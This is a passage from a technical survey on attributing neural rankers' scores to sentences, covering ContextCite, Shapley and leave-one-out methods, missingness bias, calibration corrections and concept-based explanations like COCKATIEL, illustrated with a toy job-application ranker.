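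ContextCite is a version of the linear-model procedure. It predicts log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the model gives the same answer again, because a linear model predicting *p* directly could easily give values below 0 or above 1. It keeps each sentence with probability one half, weights all the subsets equally, and fits the linear model with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero.

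The LASSO step lets the method use so few calls. With *n* sentences, of which *k* matter, the number of subsets it needs grows roughly as *k* log *n*. In one example, 32 calls were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because only two of them had much effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it was common for only a few sentences to matter in their question-answering and summarisation data. It's less clear whether this is common for rankers, since the BERT ranker and the older ranker that Qiao and Liu tested differed on this point.

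ContextCite was evaluated on Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and two Llama-3 models, using question-answering datasets and news summaries. One test deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. The other compared the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. With 32 model calls, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

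These tests favor some methods over others. No method can beat leave-one-out when the test deletes only one sentence, because leave-one-out measures the effect of that deletion, so ContextCite's advantage in that test must come from deleting several sentences. The random-deletion test favors ContextCite because it resembles the data that ContextCite fits its model to. Still, both tests measure the effect of removing text, which is the right thing to measure for contributive attribution.

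ContextCite also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few calls. Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of linear model but weights the subsets so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. A subset of *s* sentences gets the weight

(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *s*) · *s* · (*n* − *s*)]

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of subsets of that size. For a text of five sentences, the weight is 0.2 for subsets of one or four sentences and 0.067 for subsets of two or three. Most of the weight therefore goes to nearly empty and nearly full texts, which uniform sampling seldom draws when the text is long.

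Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information, and they recommend checking it on held-out subsets. The nurse example supports both points.

### Work since ContextCite

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, returned to leave-one-out but changed what it measures. Their method, ARC-JSD, deletes one sentence at a time. At each word of the original answer, it compares the model's probabilities for every possible next word before and after the deletion, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 bit. The sentence's score is the sum of these divergences over the answer.

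On three question-answering datasets and four small language models, ARC-JSD picked the sentence that human annotators had marked as evidence about 10.7% more often on average than competing methods, including ContextCite. Agreement with annotators is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that ContextCite outperforms leave-one-out.

The paper's compute comparison also needs care, because its formula for ContextCite squares the number of calls and ignores the length of the text, although each call takes more compute on a longer text. Comparing the number of calls is safer. MuSiQue, the dataset with the longest texts, averages 93.6 sentences, so leave-one-out takes about 95 calls. ContextCite takes 256 in its more thorough setting and 32 in its less thorough one.

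ARC-JSD doesn't carry over directly to a ranker that outputs a single score, because there is no distribution to compare. A divergence also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no evidence. But because the method deletes one sentence at a time, two sentences that both contain the answer could lead to the same report, since deleting either one changes little.

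MaxShapley tackles redundancy with Shapley values but avoids deleting anything. It treats whole documents as the units, because Patel and colleagues want to pay publishers whose pages contribute to an AI-written answer. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each document supports each point. The value of a set of documents is

U(I) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max over *i* in I of vᵢⱼ

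where vᵢⱼ is document *i*'s support for key point *j* and wⱼ is the weight of that point. Only the best supporting document counts for each point, and this makes the exact Shapley values easy to compute by sorting. Suppose three documents support a point at 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The first two share the support up to 0.6 equally, and the first keeps the remaining 0.3, so they get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.

In tests with six documents per question, MaxShapley's top documents on MuSiQue had an overlap of 0.88 out of 1 with human relevance labels. MaxShapley used 5.4% as much text processing as an exact Shapley calculation, and Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as much as MaxShapley for similar quality. The exact calculation was noisy partly because a language model graded a new answer for every subset. Two answers that meant the same thing received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0. A ranker that always returns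 the same score for the same text avoids this noise.

MaxShapley is unsuitable for explaining a ranker, though, because its support scores are corroborative: they come from a separate model's judgement of the documents. Taking the maximum also can't represent sentences that matter only in combination. It would correctly split the credit for the nursing licence between S1 and S2, but no support scores for S3 and S4 could make them worth nothing separately and 2 points together.

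The closest thing to a fair contest between leave-one-out and Shapley values comes from Chen and colleagues, who wanted to cut unhelpful sentences from a text before passing it to a language model. They trained a small network to give a value to any set of sentences for a question, then applied both procedures to that same network. The table shows how often each procedure placed a supporting sentence above a distracting one, along with the time taken:

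| Dataset | Sampled Shapley | Leave-one-out | Time in seconds (Shapley / leave-one-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.7835 | 0.7789 | 1.9 / 0.8 |
| MS MARCO, full | 0.7729 | 0.7726 | 89.6 / 47.2 |
| MS MARCO, smaller set | 0.7202 | 0.7175 | 72.8 / 66.6 |

The differences are tiny, even though the network was trained to give supporting sentences higher Shapley values, which should favour Shapley. In another test, the procedures had to retain all five facts that had been hidden in a long text. Leave-one-out succeeded 68.5% of the time on average. Shapley values succeeded 65.5% of the time with 50 random orders and needed about 500 orders to match leave-one-out.

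Leave-one-out and Shapley values gave different results when evidence was duplicated. Chen and colleagues wrote a ten-sentence text about a hospital's painkiller dose, in which two sentences gave the current dose and two named the officer who had issued it. Leave-one-out scored these four sentences between −0.1 and 0.1, about the same as a sentence on hallway lighting, while their Shapley values were between 0.5 and 0.8. This is one example designed to make leave-one-out fail, and the scores come from the small network rather than from a ranker. But the mechanism is the same as in application A, and job applications often repeat information, for instance in both a cover letter and a CV. On texts with little repetition, the extra computation for Shapley values may bring almost no benefit.

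### Words, sentences or passages

All these procedures work with any unit of text, but smaller units require more model calls. For an application with 20 sentences and 400 words, leave-one-out takes 21 calls by sentence and 401 by word. Testing every pair of words would take another 79,800.

Words are also harder than sentences for a linear model to handle. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran ContextCite on single words in a reading-comprehension dataset, it predicted the effects of random deletions less accurately. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. For example, deleting "not" from a sentence changes what all the other words contribute.

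Sentences can depend on each other too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John, which removes one fact and changes another. Merging such sentences into one unit avoids this. In application A, treating S3 and S4 as one unit gives that unit the correct leave-one-out value of 2.

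Removing whole passages suits long documents, and a passage that contains every copy of a fact won't score zero just because the fact is repeated. But a high score doesn't identify which sentence in the passage is responsible. Headings also need a rule for when to remove them. For HotpotQA, whose texts combine several short articles, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept an article's title as long as at least one of its sentences remained. The same rule would suit a CV, where the heading "Employment" means little once everything under it is removed.

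Attributions for different units are not interchangeable, so it is best to choose the unit before looking at the results. For example, S1 and S2 each have a leave-one-out value of 0, but a paragraph made up of the two has a value of 3.

### How the calls add up

| Procedure | Calls | 5 sentences | 20 sentences | 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 | 6 | 21 | 101 |
| Leave-one-out plus each sentence alone | 2*n* + 2 | 12 | 42 | 202 |
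| Leave-one-out plus all pairs | 1 + *n*(*n* + 1)/2 | 16 | 211 | 5,051 |
| Greedy removal to an empty text | 1 + *n*(*n* + 1)/2 | 16 | 211 | 5,051 |
| Linear model, 32 subsets | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Sampled Shapley, 50 orders | 50(*n* − 1) + 2 | 202 | 952 | 4,952 |
| Exact Shapley | 2ⁿ | 32 | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰ |

For a text of ordinary length, it is sensible to start by deleting sentences one at a time and scoring each sentence alone. Pairs and groups that look suspicious can then be tested directly. For longer texts, the linear model takes the least computation, but it must pass a check on held-out subsets. Greedy removal is slower than its number of calls suggests because each round must wait for the previous one, while the other procedures can run most or all of their calls in parallel.

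*AttriBoT* (2024) collects ways to reduce the computation that leave-one-out needs for language models. One is to reuse results that a deletion doesn't affect. In a model that reads strictly from left to right, these are the results for everything before the deleted sentence. This doesn't work for rankers like monoBERT, in which every word can influence every other. A second is to run the deletions on a smaller model, but the attributions then describe the smaller model, so someone has to repeat the important deletions on the real ranker. A third is to delete whole passages first and examine sentences only in the passages that matter. If S1 and S2 were in different passages, this search would skip the sentences in both.

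The computation needed for each subset depends on the type of ranker. A listwise ranker has to process the whole list again. With a pairwise ranker, measuring A's margin over B takes one comparison, but counting A's wins against 99 rivals takes 99. For an application of 20 sentences, sampling 50 orders would require 94,248 comparisons instead of 952, which is another reason to explain A's lead over one named rival rather than its total wins.

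## Deciding what to put in place of a removed sentence

The scoring rule for application A depends only on which sentences are present, so removing one has no side effects. With a real ranker, the score can also change because the removal shortens the text, moves the later sentences or leaves something strange in the gap.

### What each option changes besides the content

Deleting a sentence shortens the text and moves every later sentence up, which matters if the ranker scores long texts higher or gives extra weight to openings. Deletion can also make a pronoun refer to the wrong person or remove the context for another sentence. For example, S4 explains what Harrow House is, which seems irrelevant once the only mention of working there is gone. A ranker built on BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and if the software cuts off the rest, deleting an early sentence from a long text brings in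 later text that the ranker had not processed before.

Replacing each token of the sentence with its own filler preserves the input's length and the positions of the remaining tokens. The usual fillers are BERT's mask token, its token for unknown words, or a vector of zeros. But rankers are rarely trained on long runs of filler, so their output on such input is hard to predict.

Attention masking leaves the sentence in place but prevents the rest of the text from using it. Most neural rankers are transformers, which use weights called attention to combine information from other tokens into each token's vector. Masking sets the weights on the sentence's tokens to zero in every layer, so no other token receives information from them. This adds no new tokens and keeps the remaining text in its original position, but it requires access to the ranker's internals.

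The last option is to have a language model write something plausible in the gap. The text stays fluent and about as long as before, but the replacement's own content can also affect the score.

### Missingness bias

Suppose someone explains application A by masking sentences, and the ranker takes off 0.5 points for any masked sentence, regardless of its content. The leave-one-out values for S1 to S5 become 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0.5. Because of this distortion, called *missingness bias*, the filler sentence S5 appears to support the application as much as the nursing licence does, and the values add up to 6.5, although the whole text is worth only 5 points.

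The term comes from Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out small squares of photographs and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional image classifier. When half of each picture was black, the predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, because the network was responding to the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first.

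The bias also made the explanations unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the network with eight different fill colours, and the regions it picked out agreed across colours hardly more than random regions would. A vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches, did much better because the researchers could drop patches without replacing them. They assumed that text was the easy case, since a word can simply be removed from a sentence.

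Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, had already argued that text has the problem too. They object that people expect an explanation to tell them what the model learned from its data, but attributions can depend on other things. In their example, a BERT classifier is trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never appeared in the training data. The model's output for it therefore depends largely on arbitrary things like the random starting weights, and every attribution is a difference from that arbitrary number. For one particular trained model, the removal certainly caused the drop in output, so Hase and colleagues reject as too weak the common complaint that the drop might come from the strangeness of the altered input and not from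 the lost information.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the standard formula for classifiers. If *p_c* is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class *c*, and *q_c* is the share after random parts of the inputs have gone, then

MissingnessBias = Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class frequencies, and it is 0 when they match. For example, a model that answers multiple-choice questions might pick each of four letters a quarter of the time. If it picks one letter half the time once words are missing, and the other three equally often, its bias is 0.14. The formula only compares totals, so a removal method could change many individual answers and still score 0 if the changes balanced out.

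A pairwise ranker fits this formula directly, with "first text wins" and "second text wins" as the classes. A practitioner can remove random sentences from both texts at the same rate and check whether the first text's share of wins changes. Pointwise rankers need a different measure. Losing words gives a model no reason to prefer answer A, but losing sentences does give a ranker a reason to lower an application's score. The measurement therefore has to use sentences with no relevant content. One workable definition is the average of

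s(X) − s(X with a filler sentence removed)

over many texts X. For application A under masking, this is 0.5. The same test can count places lost instead of points.

### How much the removal method matters

Sridhar and colleagues measured missingness bias in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They removed random words from the questions in three ways. These are averages over removal rates of up to 90%:

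| Removal method | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each word with the made-up word UNKWORDS | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Delete the words | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Mask attention to the words | 0.027 | 0.140 |

Deletion was therefore less safe than Jain and colleagues assumed, and on MedMCQA it was worse than filler. Attention masking was best on both datasets, though only by a modest margin on MedMCQA. These figures probably overstate the bias for sentences, because deleting a sentence usually leaves grammatical text, whereas deleting random words leaves gibberish. Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias also depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. Leave-one-out on a 20-sentence text removes about 5% at a time, whereas fitting a linear model to random subsets typically removes half.

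Attention masking also did well in a comparison of six removal methods by Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026). *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* tested the methods on Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about pictures, using 100 yes/no questions about objects in photographs. The researchers first removed the whole picture and measured how far the model's answers diverged from those it gave when it received only the text. The divergence was 0.37 with attention masking, 1.38 and 1.45 when they replaced the picture's tokens with an average vector or a padding vector, and between 2.72 and 3.27 when they used a black, grey or blurred picture.

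They then used Shapley values to compute, for each question, how much the answer relied on wording rather than on the picture. The average score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61 depending on the removal method, and for wrongly answered questions even its sign depended on the method. But the order of the questions hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between attention masking and the other methods. This suggests that the choice of method matters little for comparing cases, but it is weaker evidence about the order of words or sentences within one text, because each question had a single total score. Only two of the five alternatives changed how words were removed, since the three that used a black, grey or blurred picture still removed words by attention masking.

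The effect of masking a word also depends on whether it is hidden before or after the text is encoded. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, built a system that judges sentiment in short video clips from speech, sound and facial expression. BERT turns the transcript into one vector per token, and the system normally masks a word by hiding its vectors afterwards. By then, the vectors of neighbouring words already contain information from the hidden word. For 728 clips, Kong and colleagues compared masking the most influential word this way with deleting it from the transcript and running BERT again. The rank correlation between the two effects was 0.67 for sentiment intensity and only 0.29 for the probability of the predicted class.

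Some of that disagreement has other causes, since deletion also shifted the later words and changed how much weight the system gave to the text. But the leak is real, and rankers can have it too. Leaving a sentence's vectors out of a separate encoder's final average does not remove the sentence's influence, because the other vectors were computed with it present. Removing that influence requires masking the sentence from the first layer onward.

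### Replacements from a language model

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, proposed a method called OLM that avoids ungrammatical inputs. They start from a hypothetical classifier that labels anything ungrammatical as negative. Deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would flip its prediction, so every word would look important. In a negative review, no word would. OLM works as follows:

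1. Hide one word and have a language model (they used BERT) estimate which words fit the gap.
2. Draw replacements according to those probabilities. Harbecke and Alt drew 100 per word.
3. Run the classifier on each altered text and average the outputs.
4. Subtract the average from the output for the original text.

In symbols, the relevance of word *i* is

r(xᵢ) = f(x) − Σ p(x̂ᵢ | rest of the text) · f(rest of the text with x̂ᵢ)

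where the sum runs over the possible replacements x̂ᵢ.

One test sentence was the film review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Deleting "forced" had little effect on the classifier's prediction, but OLM gave the word a high relevance. When "cold" replaced it, the probability of a negative review stayed near 1, but with "warm" or "beautiful" that probability fell below 0.001. The two methods gave different results because deletion compares "forced" with no word at all, while OLM compares it with the words writers typically put there, which include praise.

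Over whole datasets, the correlation between the two methods averaged 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The correlation is probably lowest for grammaticality because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical.

*Input marginalization*, from Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, uses the same idea but goes through the candidate words systematically:

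1. Mask one token and have BERT give a probability to each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary.
2. Keep the candidates with a probability above 0.00001.
3. Run the classifier with each candidate in the gap, and average its outputs, weighting each by the candidate's probability. Divide by the total probability of the candidates kept.
4. Convert the original output and this average to log-odds, log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and subtract the second from the first.

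The threshold leaves 791 candidates on average, and the results correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary. Raising it to 0.001 leaves 33 and lowers the correlation to 0.993.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on film reviews in which annotators had marked the sentiment of every word. Neutral words should get attributions near zero. They averaged 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with a zero vector as filler, which is good evidence that filler inflates the importance of irrelevant words. The attributions also depend on the language model. The word "film" in one review got 0.256 with ordinary BERT and 0.007 after Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews.

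Neither method extends easily from words to sentences. Two missing words give around 600,000 combinations of candidates, so a practitioner would have to sample whole sentences, as OLM samples words. Sampling 20 replacements for each of 20 sentences takes 401 calls to the ranker, compared with 21 with one replacement each. Harbecke and Alt also warn that a language model can produce grammatical text that makes no sense for the task.

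A good language model causes a different problem, because it may restore the information that the practitioner removed. If S3 is missing from application A, S4 still identifies Harrow House as a children's hospital, and a language model could easily generate a replacement that has the applicant working there. If 40% of the replacements include this, the average score is 0.4 · 6 + 0.6 · 4 = 4.8, and the relevance of S3 falls from 2 to 1.2. A relevance of zero now means that a sentence does as well as a typical sentence in that place, rather than that it adds nothing. Filler such as S5 could get a negative value because most applicants would have used the space better.

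### Correcting the outputs instead

Sridhar and colleagues leave the altered input alone and correct what comes out. Their method, MCal, takes the classifier's raw scores *z*, one for each class, and replaces them with

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. With four answer letters, this is only 20 numbers. To find them, MCal uses pairs of clean and altered inputs, and adjusts W and b until the corrected output for the altered input predicts the class that the model chose for the clean one. The classifier itself stays frozen. Because bias depends on how much is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each removal rate.

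They tested MCal on eight medical datasets, made up of three image datasets, three tabular datasets and the two sets of exam questions. For Llama-3.1-8B with UNKWORDS as filler, MCal cut the bias from 0.161 to 0.0009 on MedQA and from 0.189 to 0.009 on MedMCQA. Fine-tuning the model on questions with missing words gave biases of 0.170 on MedQA and 0.152 on MedMCQA. MCal had an advantage in this comparison because it used a different correction for each removal rate. With a single correction for all rates, it usually did worse than retraining.

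A low bias score also doesn't show that the explanations improved. The score measures only class frequencies, which MCal pushes back to where they were by training on altered inputs to recover the clean predictions. The direct evidence about explanations comes from brain scans, where the regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved more of the model's confidence after the correction. In a small text case study with GPT-4o-mini, medically informative words such as "hematuria" gained importance. Sridhar and colleagues say this still needs expert validation and further tests of faithfulness.

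It is also unclear whether the corrected attributions describe the original model or the corrected one. Sridhar and colleagues write that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and they expect people to deploy the corrected version, in which case explaining that version is appropriate. An applicant rejected by the uncorrected ranker, however, needs an explanation of that ranker. Correcting its response to masks arguably doesn't misrepresent the decision, because the ranker scored no masked application when it made the decision. But the corrected score is then an estimate of what the ranker would have given the application if the sentence could be removed without any effect from the mask. That estimate can't be checked, because there is no such removal to compare it with.

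Retraining the model makes the same problem worse. Hase and colleagues add copies of the training texts with most of the words missing, so that the model becomes familiar with such inputs. This lowers its accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The method works well for someone still building a ranker, but in an audit of a ranker already in use, it would explain the retrained model instead of the one being audited.

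The training target creates another problem for rankers, because MCal is trained to recover the clean prediction even when the missing words were the reason for it. Suppose a practitioner adapts it to application A by adding a constant to the masked scores so that their average matches the clean score of 6.0. The masked scores are 5.5, 5.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 5.5, which average 4.7, so the constant is 1.3. The attributions become −0.8, −0.8, 1.2, 1.2 and −0.8. The correction removes the 0.5 points caused by masking, but it also removes 0.8 points of real effect, so three harmless sentences now appear to hurt the application.

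With only one score, W is a single number. If W is positive, the correction cannot change the order of the leave-one-out values, because it applies the same formula to every single-sentence removal. If masking exaggerates one sentence's effect more than another's, a linear correction of the score will not fix it.

### Filler controls

A simpler remedy is to measure the side effect on a sentence that should not matter and subtract it. In application A, masking S5 lowers the score by 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from all five values gives 0, 0, 2, 2 and 0, which are the correct leave-one-out values.

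This works only because masking itself lowers the score by the same amount for every sentence. Suppose instead that it lowers the score more for longer sentences, by 0.2 for S1 and S2, 0.5 for S3 and S5, and 1.1 for S4. The measured values are then 0.2, 0.2, 2.5, 3.1 and 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 turns them into −0.3, −0.3, 2, 2.6 and 0. The licence seems to count against the applicant, and S4 seems more important than S3, although the ranker's score depends equally on both.

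Matching the control to each sentence reduces this error:

1. Insert an irrelevant sentence of similar length next to the sentence in question, and score the text.
2. Remove the irrelevant sentence by the same method, and score the text again.
3. Subtract the second score from the first, and take the difference off the real sentence's attribution.

This takes two extra calls per sentence, or one with plain deletion, because deleting the inserted sentence restores the original text. The control sentence may not be neutral, though. MacAvaney and colleagues raised monoBERT's scores by adding irrelevant sentences, so averaging over several controls with different wording is safer.

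For whole sentences, plain deletion is a reasonable default, because short texts are common in rankers' inputs and runs of mask tokens are rare. The most important removals are worth repeating with attention masking, or with filler if the ranker's internals are inaccessible. If a sentence matters under only one of the two methods, the report should give both values and name the methods.

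## Projecting concept scores back onto sentences

Deleting S3 from application A lowers its score by 2 points, but that number doesn't show whether the ranker responded to the six years, the name Harrow House or the confident tone. A concept score can separate these possibilities, and re-projection then ties the concept to a sentence. For example, in *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap marks the parts of the photograph that influenced the label. CRAFT linked those parts to two concepts, dirt and the ski trousers people wear when they shovel snow.

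### Where concept scores come from

The most direct way to find a concept's direction is to use labelled examples. For a concept such as relevant experience, a practitioner collects texts that show it and texts that don't, records the model's activations for both, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept's direction is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and a text's concept score is the dot product of its activation with that direction. Each concept needs its own examples, so this method is limited to concepts that someone has chosen in advance.

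If application A is one of the examples, its concept score will be too high, because its own activation helped to set the direction. The method in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* avoids this by leaving each text out when building the direction used to score it. The error can be large. Suppose the direction is the average of 50 unrelated random activations, each of length 1, in a space of 4,000 dimensions. One of those 50 texts scores about 0.14, while a new text usually scores within 0.02 of zero.

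Matrix factorisation needs no labels. It stacks the activations of many texts into a matrix *H*, with one row per text, and looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

*H* ≈ *UV*ᵀ

Each column of *V* is a concept direction, and each row of *U* holds one text's concept scores. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that three common techniques solve this problem and differ only in their constraints. K-means clustering allows one concept per text, so it could capture A's licence or A's experience but not both. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows any mixture, including negative scores, but it finds the directions of greatest variation and can miss a licence that every application mentions. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows several concepts per text but no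 negative numbers, so a concept can only add to an activation.

They compared the three on ResNet-50, using photographs from ten classes. Lower is better in both columns:

| Technique | Reconstruction error | Change in concepts between samples |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.08 |

PCA reconstructs the activations with the least error, but its concepts depend heavily on which photographs are used. NMF's error is almost as low and its concepts are far more consistent, so it is the recommended method.

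A sparse autoencoder also rewrites activations as combinations of directions, but it learns many more of them. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list of feature scores *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

*z* = σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁), *ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Training makes *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible while the function σ sets all but a few entries of *z* to zero. NMF usually produces a few dozen concepts at most, whereas sparse autoencoders often have tens of thousands of features.

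Neither technique produces names for its concepts, so someone has to read the texts that score highest on each one and describe what they share. When there are thousands of features, a language model usually does this. The description is therefore a guess based on the strongest cases. A feature described as "nursing experience" might also respond weakly to any mention of a hospital, and application A could be one of those weak cases.

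### From tokens to one score per document

A transformer produces one activation per token, so a concept can have a separate score at every token. *Pooling* combines these scores into one for the document. Common choices are the sum, the mean, the maximum, the score at the last token, and the score at a special token that BERT-style models use to represent the whole text.

Pooling also affects what a later removal can find. Suppose each of A's five sentences has 20 tokens, and the concept "nursing licence" scores 1 on one token in S1, 1 on one token in S2, and 0 everywhere else. If deleting a sentence leaves the other token scores alone, the document scores are:

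| Pooling | Full text | S1 deleted | S5 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

S1 and S2 each get credit with the sum, but neither does with the maximum. With the mean, deleting the filler sentence S5 raises the score, so S5 seems to count against the licence.

The best pooling method depends on the task. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested which method best detects whether a concept is present. On a collection of student essays, the maximum reached an F1 of 0.64 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is best), compared with 0.55 for the special token, 0.51 for the mean and 0.42 for the last token. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) got slightly better search results from the sum than from the maximum, and they suggest that repeated weak signals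 are useful evidence of what a document is about. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoder features to classify toxic and harmful text. Summing each feature over the tokens and recording only whether the total exceeded 1 worked about as well as keeping the strongest features at each token.

When explaining an existing ranker, it is safer to use the same pooling as the ranker. If the ranker averages its token vectors, max pooling can detect a concept very well even though the ranker did not use it to compute the score.

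Some newer methods pool activations before extracting features. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations over each conversation turn and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Each turn then has a fixed number of active features, however long it is. A language model judged that these features described the turn's general character more completely than token-level features did.

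Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, did the same with chunks of 32 to 512 tokens in the language model Qwen3.5-9B. In a random sample of features, 34.8% responded to a stable idea rather than to a phrase or a punctuation mark, compared with 17.2% for a token-level autoencoder. They also looked for features that detect backtracking, where someone abandons a plan and tries another. After they removed cue words such as "wait" from the passages, the chunk-level feature still detected 66% of cases, and the token-level features detected under 5%.

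Another version learns to predict the neighbouring chunk instead of rebuilding the chunk it is given. Wang and colleagues tested how well it could pick out a chunk's neighbour from the same document among other candidates when the two shared little wording. The right chunk was in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level autoencoder.

These results come from a language model rather than a ranker, but someone explaining a ranking usually wants broad concepts such as "relevant experience". However, a feature of an average has no scores for individual tokens. Even the shortest chunk, at 32 tokens, can contain more than one sentence, so to find the sentence responsible, a practitioner has to change the text and compute the feature again.

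### COCKATIEL step by step

COCKATIEL is the clearest model for doing this with text. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, developed it to explain sentiment classifiers, mainly ones built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The procedure is:

1. Take texts that the classifier puts in one class, such as positive film reviews, and cut them into excerpts. An excerpt can be a whole text, a sentence of at least six words or a clause.
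2. Record the classifier's activations for each excerpt at a late layer where no activation is negative.
3. Factorise the activations with NMF to get the concept directions *V* and the concept scores *U*.
4. Rank the concepts by how much the classifier's output depends on them.
5. For a text someone wants explained, compute its score on each concept. Remove one word or clause, compute the concept scores again with the same *V*, and subtract.

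In step 4, Jourdan and colleagues multiply each concept score by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activation from the altered scores, and run the rest of the classifier on it. They repeat this many times and calculate each concept's *total Sobol index*:

Sₖ = E[Var(Y | all the random numbers except concept *k*'s)] / Var(Y)

Y is the classifier's output. The numerator is the average variance of Y when only concept *k*'s random number changes, so it includes any effect the concept has in combination with others.

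In the nurse ranker, concept 1 is the licence (S1 or S2, weight 3) and concept 2 is the experience (S3 and S4 together, weight 2). With random multipliers *m*₁ and *m*₂, A's score is 1 + 3*m*₁ + 2*m*₂. The Sobol indices are 9/13 and 4/13, or 0.69 and 0.31. The licence has 60% of the two concepts' combined weight but accounts for 69% of the variance, because variance scales with the square of the weight. A concept with a weight of −3 would also get 0.69, so a Sobol index can't show whether a concept helps or hurts.

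The re-projection in step 5 is ordinary occlusion with a concept score as the target:

φ(*k*, *j*) = *u*ₖ(X) − *u*ₖ(X without *j*)

Here *u*ₖ(X) is text X's score on concept *k*, and *j* is the word or clause. The published formula computes this score by fitting one concept direction at a time. CRAFT, the image method that COCKATIEL builds on, fits all the directions together, which can give different scores when they overlap. For example, if concept 1 points along (1, 0) and concept 2 along (1, 1), a text with the activation (1, 1) contains only concept 2. Fitting concept 1 alone still gives it a score of 1, while fitting both together gives it 0. The joint fit is therefore better for telling related concepts apart.

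Jourdan and colleagues tested the concept ranking and the re-projection differently. To test the ranking, they deleted concepts one by one from the activations for film reviews. The classifier's output fell faster when they deleted concepts in the Sobol order than in a random order, and it fell much more slowly than either when they reversed the Sobol order. This is causal evidence that the concepts matter to the classifier in roughly the order given.

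Jourdan and colleagues tested the re-projection on 994 beer reviews in which annotators had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. The classifier had been trained only to predict whether the overall rating was above 3. With 20 concepts, the F1 between highlighted and annotated text was 0.69 for appearance, 0.48 for taste, 0.38 for aroma and 0.32 for palate. The average was 0.47, compared with 0.41 for ConRAT, the best competing method, which needs a specially trained model. But they chose the best-matching concept for each aspect using the same annotated reviews on which they reported the F1. The test also measures agreement with human annotations, and they note that it doesn't account for how much the classifier relied on each concept. A separate test is needed to check whether a concept's score depends on the text it highlights.

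COCKATIEL would need some changes to work on a ranker. A ranker has no classes, so the excerpts could come from texts that it places near the top for many queries. In a joint encoder, each excerpt would also need to be paired with a query. COCKATIEL replaces removed tokens with zeros, which can cause missingness bias, so plain deletion is a better default. The requirement for non-negative activations is a bigger problem. Jourdan and colleagues met it by adding a layer function that sets negative values to zero and then fine-tuning the model. Doing this in an audit would mean explaining an altered ranker, so a sparse autoencoder, which accepts negative activations, is usually more practical.

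### Locating a concept without removing sentences

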